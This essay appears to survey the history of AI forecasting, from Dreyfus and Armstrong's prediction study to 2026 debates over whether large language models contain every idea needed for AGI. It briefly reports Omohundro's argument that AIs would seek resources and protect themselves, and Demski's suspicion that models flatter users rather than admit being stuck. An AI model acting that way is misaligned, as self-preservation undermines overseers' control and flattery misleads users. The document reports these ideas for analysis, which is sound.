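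This explains why a program could do well on small problems and then suddenly stop improving. A good heuristic helps greatly, but only with proofs up to a certain length. If it leaves two of the ten rules to consider at each step, there are about a million sequences to search at 20 steps, but again more than 10^18 at 60 steps. Researchers who tested the heuristic only on short proofs could easily have thought they had solved the problem.

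According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, Lighthill argued from this history of disappointment that further optimism was unjustified, and recommended ending all British funding for AI. The letter's writer objected that if exponential growth was the only obstacle, somebody might soon find heuristics good enough to overcome it. In many areas, developers eventually did. DeepMind's Go programs, for example, learned from millions of positions which moves deserved attention. Lighthill had correctly described the limits of the programs he reviewed, but he could not infer from them whether anyone would find a better method.

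The explosion also explains some of the five cases much better than others. It fits GPS and planning in a world of blocks, but the Georgetown program's main problem was that it lacked the knowledge to choose between meanings, and a faster search through its 250 entries would not have helped. Cyc's designers were trying to avoid the explosion by replacing search with knowledge.

### The first-step fallacy

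Dreyfus found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers succeeded early with simple tasks, made optimistic forecasts and then met unexpected difficulties. They still counted each improvement as progress towards human intelligence. A leading collection of AI papers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, climbing a tree would count as progress towards the moon.

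Bar-Hillel had already explained why this mistake is easy to make. Researchers in machine translation had quickly solved a large number of problems, which made a working system seem "just around the corner", but the few problems that remained were the hardest. A team that solves 90 of the 100 problems on its list in two years may still need 50 years to solve the last ten.

The Decoder's *The four big misconceptions of AI research* quotes Dreyfus's later description of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards general intelligence, so that any improvement, "no matter how trivial, counts as progress". He thought that a gap separated the programs of his time from human intelligence, and that a series of small improvements would never close it.

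To say where the gap was, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view of digital computers in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Suitable |
| Informal activity | Using everyday language, guessing riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Unable to do it |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, basic logic | Suitable |
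| Complex formal systems | Chess, difficult proofs | Useful only to a small extent |

Dreyfus predicted where AI would fail, which was more informative than saying that early success proves little. His prediction fit the programs of the next two decades quite well. But he also thought that informal activity would require an entirely different sort of computer. That part was wrong, since LLMs now use everyday language and solve riddles on digital computers. The gap he had noticed was between hand-written rules and learned behaviour, and a digital computer can run a program that learns.

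Papert replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a paper subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies", in which he made fun of the argument that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. A year later, he and Minsky published their own pessimistic guess about neural networks with more layers.

The charge of a first-step fallacy is hardest to apply to the perceptron. Anyone who thought in 1958 that a larger perceptron would be enough for human-level intelligence was making the mistake that Bar-Hillel described, because a single layer could not solve even the two-input problem, however wide it was. But the perceptron was a first step toward modern networks, which still multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and adjust the weights after errors. A critic who dismissed Rosenblatt's line of research because of his machine's limits would therefore have been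 wrong.

A firework may be a better comparison than a tree. It works on the same principle as a moon rocket, but anyone who concluded from it that reaching the moon required only a bigger firework would have left out liquid fuel, guidance and much else. The first-step charge is a good objection to someone who infers that nothing is missing, but it doesn't show that the approach can't succeed. To show that, a critic has to identify an obstacle that no later addition can remove, as Minsky and Papert did for single-layer perceptrons but not for multilayer ones.

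Some researchers did identify what was missing. Dreyfus quotes a survey of pattern recognition by Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who wrote that no program could yet generate its own features. A letter-recognition program, for instance, could learn how much weight to give a curve or a crossbar, but a person had to tell it to look for them. Selfridge and Neisser could "barely guess" how to overcome this limitation. Networks trained by backpropagation later overcame it by learning their own features in the middle layers.

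Dreyfus thought even this diagnosis might be too optimistic, because one program could already generate some features and still recognised patterns rigidly. In hindsight, Selfridge and Neisser were closer to the answer. Their example also shows that researchers can know what is missing without knowing how long it will take to find. More than 20 years passed before researchers showed convincingly that backpropagation could supply the missing piece.

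### How a later study graded famous predictions

Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of AI prediction deserve trust. They first sorted predictions by type, such as dates, plans and claims about obstacles, and by what supported them, such as a model, a comparison with similar cases or expert judgement. They then restated each prediction as a falsifiable claim, looked for hidden assumptions and asked how reliable it should have seemed at the time.

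Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. They concluded that such dates contain little useful information. Experts in this field rarely get quick feedback on their forecasts, and expert judgement tends to be poor without feedback.

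Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous cases, separate from the five programs above. The earliest was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language, forming concepts and self-improvement. Armstrong's group found the proposal sensible for its time, because the organisers included some of the leading experts on computing, divided the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. But every task turned out to be far harder than the organisers expected.

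Dreyfus, by contrast, was an outsider with no training in AI who contradicted the experts in an aggressive tone. Armstrong and colleagues judge that people in 1965 had good reasons to doubt him, yet he was often right, and for the right reasons. His mistake was mainly to take his conclusions too far, for example by suggesting that computers might be close to their limits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the only case with numerical scores. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions he made in 1999 about 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments and rated only 42% as true or weakly true, even though they could count predictions that had come true by 2011. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues still considered 42% impressive because many predictions were specific, and they gave much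 of the credit to his extrapolation of trends in computer hardware.

The other two cases were less about success or failure. Armstrong and colleagues extracted three testable predictions from Searle's Chinese room argument, including that symbol-based programs would not succeed. They also examined Steve Omohundro's argument that many kinds of AI would seek resources and try to protect themselves. They thought it showed that this could happen, but not that it was very likely.

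The study is more useful for explaining why predictions fail than for measuring how often they do. Its cases are few, famous and very different from one another, and the authors relied on their own judgement to grade all of them except Kurzweil's. Its strongest result is the contrast between Dartmouth and Dreyfus, because the usual signs of reliability would have favoured Dartmouth, which was wrong.

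Armstrong and colleagues also separate "grind", work that more effort and resources can be expected to finish, from insight, which requires a new idea. Managers can often predict grind quite well. Insight is much harder to predict, and the study compares it to solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dated from 1859 and that nobody had solved. By this reasoning, a forecaster who wants to give a precise date for AGI first has to show that only grind remains. Armstrong and colleagues thought that few did so convincingly, with the case for emulating brains among the exceptions.

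### What base rate the record supports

In all five early programs, the ingredients that people had in mind proved insufficient:

| Program | What optimists thought remained | What the goal later needed |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM | More words and about 100 rules | Learning from huge collections of text |
| Logic Theorist and GPS | Moderate extrapolation from existing programs | Learned judgement about which steps to try |
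| Perceptron | A larger machine | Training for several layers, with far more data and compute |
| SHRDLU | Larger and connected worlds | Language and knowledge learned from text |
| Cyc | Entering enough common sense by hand | Learning from text without that knowledge |

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this into a probability. If a kind of claim has been right s times in n cases, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next one will be right is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes in five cases, the chance is about 14%. The data are also compatible with a much higher rate. If 45% of such claims were true, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

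The five cases aren't independent, though even this calculation assumes they are. Four relied on rules or facts written by hand and lacked a powerful way to learn from data, so they may be one mistake repeated four times. If they count as one case and the perceptron as another, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one in four.

A bigger problem is that people remember failed claims about thinking machines as examples of folly, but seldom write about correct claims that a project needs only engineering, because those soon look obvious. If researchers made 20 comparable claims, five of them right, and historians later discussed five of the failures and none of the successes, readers would see only failures, even though 25% of the claims were right. Nobody has a complete list of such claims, so nobody can correct for this bias properly.

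If an earlier claim to have the main ideas for AGI itself had been right, and developers had acted on it, AGI would already exist and people would no longer be arguing about which ideas it needs. As long as they are still arguing, the past success rate will be zero, even if the next claim is true. The number of failures is still some evidence, but it depends on which programs people count.

Pessimists have a poor record too. Bar-Hillel thought good automatic translation was impossible, Dreyfus thought everyday language was beyond digital computers, and Minsky and Papert expected little from networks with more layers. They all found real faults in existing systems and then doubted that anyone would overcome them. The same selection problem applies here, because people also like to repeat failed predictions that something would never happen.

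The record therefore supports a fairly low starting estimate, perhaps 10% to 40%, that an impressive prototype contains every necessary idea. It can't justify a more exact figure, and evidence about the particular prototype should quickly outweigh it. The early optimists had no evidence that any of the five programs would keep improving as developers increased its compute many thousandfold, so their failures are weaker evidence about a prototype that has improved in this way.

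## Large language models as the candidate prototype

LLMs are better evidence than any of the five early programs, because they have kept improving for years as developers multiplied the compute. People have cited them in support of the sufficiency claim since 2020, long enough to compare the first claims with what developers later had to add.

### Three claims between 2020 and 2023

In 2017 most of the field was betting on agents trained from scratch. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* (Burry, Clark and colleagues), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls that the leading laboratories were training these agents on games such as *StarCraft* and *Dota 2*, in the hope that a series of harder and harder tasks would make them generally capable. The agents became superhuman at the tasks they had trained on, but their ability did not extend to other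 tasks. A few people bet instead on training transformers on huge amounts of data, guided by scaling laws.

OpenAI's GPT-3 made that bet look good in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had programmed GPT-3 or a smaller version with 13 billion weights to add. Given some solved sums, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, and five-digit numbers 9% of the time. The smaller version got two-digit sums right about half the time.

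In the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design that scales well, they can simply train larger and larger versions of it, and that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict the data. GPT-3's developers were more cautious. They warned that text prediction might eventually reach a limit, and suggested getting past it by learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images.

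The boldest claim came from Nando de Freitas, who helped develop Gato, a system that Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described in May 2022. Gato was a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights that learned to imitate experts on 604 tasks, such as playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of them. After an opinion article argued that AGI was still far off, de Freitas replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and innovative data.

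Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (March 2023), they wrote that it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete AGI. They also listed what it lacked, including long-term memory, continual learning, planning and the ability to make conceptual leaps, and thought that progress might require going beyond next-word prediction. For example, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer when they asked how many primes lie between 150 and 250, but the right one when they told it to list the primes first.

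### What developers added afterwards

| Addition | Came after | Older than GPT-3? | Missing breakthrough or ordinary development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | GPT-3 (Gato did not use it) | Yes | Ordinary development with a large effect |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | All three | In parts | The best candidate for a missing breakthrough |
| Tools, such as web search and running code | All three, as a trained skill | Yes | Ordinary development |
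| Memory, through notes and longer contexts | All three | Yes | Ordinary development that leaves continual learning unsolved |

In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But Christiano and colleagues had already used the method on games and robots in 2017, and GPT-3's developers had named it as a likely next step.

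Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to classify. Before 2023 it didn't seem to work, because models made too many mistakes per step to reach correct answers that training could reinforce. Once scaling had made models reliable enough, even a simple version worked well, and DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of R1's training. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored about 70% in 2024, roughly as well as people with doctorates in those fields.

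That history makes the method look like a known idea that had become practical. But scaling without it was a poor substitute. GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o but had no such training, scored below o1 on an index that combines many benchmarks. So making models bigger was not enough on any budget developers had. The claim that the ideas of 2020 were enough to get this far has held up much better, provided that combining reinforcement learning with written reasoning counts as engineering rather than as a new idea.

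De Freitas's version is the hardest to judge because he had already listed "smarter memory" as a scaling challenge. If a researcher solved continual learning with an idea as important as the transformer, a defender could still say that De Freitas predicted it. To use his claim, a forecaster would first have to specify which discoveries would count against it.

### A confident doubt that failed

Some predictions about what LLMs could never do have failed more clearly. In 2022 Yann LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. In 2023 GPT-4 correctly answered that the object would move with the table.

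LeCun was probably right that people seldom write this fact down. But they often describe its consequences, such as cups spilling when somebody bumps into a table or waiters carrying trays, and a model that predicts those descriptions well can learn the underlying rule. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about the box in the pen. Both men correctly identified something machines didn't know, but concluded too quickly that no amount of text could teach it to them. The failed example doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that a system would learn about the physical world more efficiently by observing it.

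Optimists have chosen bad examples too. In the podcast interview *Grant Sanderson* (Patel), Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson correctly predicted that it would be another benchmark.

### Rising ceilings and new concepts

Demski first defended a short timeline to AGI in the debate with Benson-Tilsen by comparing models to students. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because the training data came from humans. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated and turned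 to how developers had already raised the limit set by human data.

A language model trained only to imitate human text is limited by what people write. Human feedback raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, though in practice it achieves somewhat less, because raters work quickly and the reward model learns their judgement only in part. Automatically checked rewards raise the limit again, to a level not set by human text or human judgement. Demski expects some of the skill gained from checked rewards to carry over to tasks that no program can check.

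An audience member suggested that such training could approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from what people already know. Demski added an "inductive closure", which also includes any pattern a model can infer from examples, then everything that follows from those patterns, and so on. Even the deductive closure would exceed what any human expert can do, since no one knows more than a small part of human knowledge.

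LLMs were well short of this at the time. Demski found that they could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like a good interactive textbook, but made basic mistakes when a question went slightly beyond the textbook. Their proofs of new theorems usually assumed the conclusion at some step, and newer models still made such errors in ways that were harder to spot. Demski suspected that training had taught the models to satisfy the user rather than admit they were stuck. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 support the view that this weakness was not fundamental.

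They don't directly answer Benson-Tilsen's main objection, which is that success on many tasks does not show the power to form new concepts. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes having an idea "originarily", which means being the origin of one's own grasp of it, from copying it. A pupil who works out alone that the angles of any triangle add up to 180 degrees has the idea originarily, even though other people had it first. People have already formed the concepts that most tasks require, so a system can do a huge number of tasks with copied concepts. Success on more such tasks would be weak evidence that it could form a concept nobody had given it.

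Demski compared this to "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which believers point to whatever science has not yet explained. There are many ways to distinguish LLMs from people, and a critic can easily pick something LLMs merely haven't done yet and call it fundamental. Demski asked instead for a concrete prediction, perhaps about a test of analogies similar to ARC-AGI. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 about a year later is the kind of result one would expect on Demski's view. It isn't decisive, because Astra may have been able to describe the games with concepts it already had, such as walls and guards.

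They agreed on the source of their disagreement. Demski thinks near-term training methods can represent the important parts of intelligence and that near-term training data will reward them, while Benson-Tilsen sees little reason to believe either. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out unfamiliar things. By Demski's summary, LLMs' intelligence is mostly crystallised and a little fluid, while Benson-Tilsen considers it entirely crystallised. A little fluid intelligence would be enough for Demski's argument if it grows with scale. These views led Demski to give about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and Benson-Tilsen to give less than a 4% chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by 2030.

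### Whack-a-mole

According to the whack-a-mole argument, each failing that is fixed suggests others nobody has listed, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular failing. Demski's first answer was that capabilities researchers can keep retrying, while for safety researchers the first problem they miss in a superintelligent system could be fatal.

Retrying leads to success only if each fix uncovers fewer than one new failing on average. Suppose developers know of 20 failings and can fix 20 a year. If every two fixes reveal one more, there are 40 failings in all and the work takes two years. If every ten fixes reveal nine more, there are 200 and it takes ten years. If every fix reveals another, the work never ends. Developers would fix 20 failings in the first year in all three cases, so their record of fixes does not show which case they are in. The calculation assumes that every failing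 takes equally long to fix, but one might require an idea that nobody has for decades.

Demski's other answer was that developers don't have to fix everything themselves. LLMs only have to become good enough at AI research to take over the fixing, even if they keep some basic limitations. Benson-Tilsen accepted that automation would speed up the search for AGI but doubted that it would more than double the pace. In his view, the important ideas take deep context and long struggle, and most researchers never have one. Demski thought this was the wrong comparison, because programmers who set out to improve an ordinary algorithm can often make it 10 or 100 times faster.

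There is now a measurement close to Benson-Tilsen's figure. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. This supports Demski's view of how useful LLMs would become to researchers. It counts against Benson-Tilsen only if well-scoped tasks are what stand between current systems and AGI.

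### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability that experts most often say is missing. Demis Hassabis told a summit in India that models, once released, are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, 2026). An LLM can use what a user tells it as long as the text is in its context, and developers can have it write notes for later sessions, but neither changes its weights.

Simply training the model further on each day's experience causes what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so changing them to fit new examples damages older abilities. One known remedy is to mix in old examples. Another, which DeepMind published in 2017, makes important weights harder to change by minimising

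L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new examples, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* its old value. Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect them. If one weight has 100 times the F of another, moving it by the same amount costs 100 times as much.

More recent work changes fewer weights. In 2025 Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used unusually often when processing new text. Teaching the model new facts by ordinary training cut its score on an older set of questions by 89%. Updating only the selected slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. The method combines older techniques, and the test involved learning facts rather than a job.

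More dramatic claims appeared in August 2026 about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI's model apparently updates its weights in real time while reading a document. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) passed on an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Neither report cites a paper or a test result.

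Even if the description is accurate, the basic idea is not new. In 2010, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues let a recurrent language model keep adjusting its weights as it read test text, and several groups have since built versions for transformers. Nobody has published a version that a large model can use for months, deciding what is worth remembering without losing old skills. If SSI has one, it may have found a missing idea or made an old one work at scale, and outsiders could tell which only from the details. Published work offers many partial solutions to continual learning but no complete one.

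The lack of continual learning may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's view that learning within the context falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and that the remaining difference from human learning probably doesn't matter. Mowshowitz adds that continual learning has a practical problem, because whatever a model learns on the job could be lost when its developer replaces it two months later.

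Benson-Tilsen doubts that continual learning would be enough, because an LLM that kept training on new experience with current methods would still need many examples for each partial concept and would still not reshape its concepts to fit a new situation as people do. If that is right, a company could solve catastrophic forgetting completely and still have a model that gains knowledge but never gets better at thinking.

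### Where people stood in 2026

Amodei makes the clearest current version of the sufficiency claim. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". Mowshowitz lists the seven things that matter under this hypothesis: compute, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, a goal that scales, and two technical conditions that keep training stable. The list doesn't include new theories of intelligence. Amodei gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years.

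In December 2025 Hassabis expected one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo, according to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*. In a January interview published by Kantrowitz (2026) as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he left open whether scaling existing ideas would be enough, but leaned towards needing "one or two more really big, insightful innovations". He said that nobody had yet found a way for a model to change through experience, and that methods like those behind AlphaZero had worked in games but it was unclear whether they would work in the messy real world. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be the only one.

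He then put AGI five to ten years away. His definition required physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. In May, having grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, he told Axios that 2029 was possible. By October his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

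These forecasts are consistent with Hassabis still expecting breakthroughs. In April he thought that AGI required several major advances, including continual learning and better memory, though he saw a "very good chance" of reaching it within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. If two ideas are missing and have to come in order, a median wait of two and a half years implies an average of about a year and a half for each. By the same reasoning, the middle of his January range implied four and a half years for each. So he had either come to think fewer ideas were missing or come to expect them about three times as fast.

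After Hassabis moved his forecast to about 2030, the psychologist Gary Marcus sided with the earlier one in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus agreed with Hassabis's January definition of AGI and his reasons for caution, and predicted no AGI this decade. AI has since produced some mathematical results that a sceptic might have expected to take much longer, although mostly by answering questions that people had already asked.

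Sutskever has taken a middle position since November 2025. He divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks the field has returned to research. According to 机器之心, he expects more data, parameters and compute to bring further progress, but thinks they are unlikely to repeat the leaps of the past decade. His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. When Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, he said he had research that deserved scaling, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). This implies that an idea was missing and that he may have it. Nvidia saw the secret research before investing, which shows that an informed investor found it promising, but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use.

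LeCun remains the best-known advocate of a foundation other than LLMs. He left Meta and started a company to build a "world model", the kind of system he had been proposing. In the January interview, Hassabis rejected LeCun's view that LLMs are a dead end. LeCun now disagrees with the optimists more about method than about dates, since by early 2025 he too was talking about AGI in several years.

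Patel changed his mind most publicly. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics had convinced him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. He replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

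He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value the invention of group theory more than a list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know which training method works better, and they can measure that. Patel reports a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of them already knew that attention helped. If major advances are often waiting in the literature like this, very persistent systems with knowledge of many fields could find them even if they were not good at posing deep questions.

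A commenter, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing the measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested several measures, including prediction error on unseen text and how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. The first would not have shown the value of reasoning models, since o1 and GPT-4o have almost the same prediction error. On the second, systems would now score close to the maximum if the games were ARC's. Companies did find and improve reasoning models by measuring their success at mathematics and programming, so these problems don't refute Patel, but there is still no good measure for learning a job over a year.

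Despite his new forecast, Patel does not support the sufficiency claim. He still considers GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do his video editor's work, and he thinks its poor ability to learn is a real limit. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to supply whatever is missing.

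Others who follow the field closely consider such an acceleration less likely. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, both of which will be easy to check.

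### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, went further than any of these forecasts and answered yes. They argue that people accept one another as intelligent on the basis of increasingly demanding evidence, without a single decisive test, and should treat machines the same way. Erika Johnson of the University of California summarises their three levels:

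1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test.
2. Expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve.

They consider the first two met, and the third too strict because almost everyone would fail it. They also reject hypotheses that are revised after every success to predict failure just beyond what AI has achieved, which is essentially Demski's complaint.

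*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus published on his newsletter, replies mainly that benchmarks measure particular abilities under controlled conditions and so don't establish generality. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same thing.

The second objection matters more here. A person with severe amnesia can still be generally intelligent, so a model that forgets everything between sessions might be too. But such a person could not do most jobs for long, and a model with the same problem does not match capable humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. The sufficiency claim was already true in February 2026 under the definition Chen and colleagues use. It remained open under stricter definitions, and their argument gives forecasters no reason to expect the remaining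 abilities to come from known methods.

OpenAI's leaders disagreed about the term "AGI" when the company released Astra in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Days earlier, Sam Altman had called AGI a very poorly defined term at best. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

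### The four premises applied to today's models

Getting from an unfinished prototype to the sufficiency claim takes four premises, and the one about resources has fairly good support for the next few years. Companies can still afford much larger training runs, and Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations per run for most of its models. Data for long, messy projects is a more serious constraint, because a model cannot quickly collect a thousand years of experience at running a business. The premise is also less well supported after about 2030, when spending on compute can hardly keep growing at the present rate.

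There is strong evidence that the models' failings are shrinking, but much weaker evidence that scaling is the cause. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, and models that could not play ARC's unfamiliar games in March played them nearly perfectly by September. However, Kaplan credits algorithms for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so the models of 2026 are partly new prototypes rather than larger copies of an old one. Anyone who argues that these models show no breakthroughs remain has to show that the algorithmic gains came from ordinary engineering, and the companies have not published enough for outsiders to check.

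It is less certain that the improvement will continue all the way to AGI. No general plateau is visible, and several plateaus that critics expected turned out to be limits of one training method. But Hassabis said in April that the returns from scaling were somewhat smaller than at first, and the fastest gains have been on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found that no model met Epoch's standard on any of Epoch's own tasks, which suggests that progress on open-ended work may follow a different curve. Nobody has measured that curve over enough compute to predict how it will continue.

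The least supported premise is that today's models already contain every ingredient. Human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning both came from ideas researchers already had in 2020, which is a reason to expect the next addition to come from known ideas too. But Hassabis and Sutskever have said that the next step probably needs new ideas, and nobody has demonstrated continual learning in a large model over months of work. Patel argues that AGI could be reached even if this premise is false, because models that lack an ingredient might still discover it. AGI would then arrive when optimists expect it, although the sceptics would have been right that an idea was missing.
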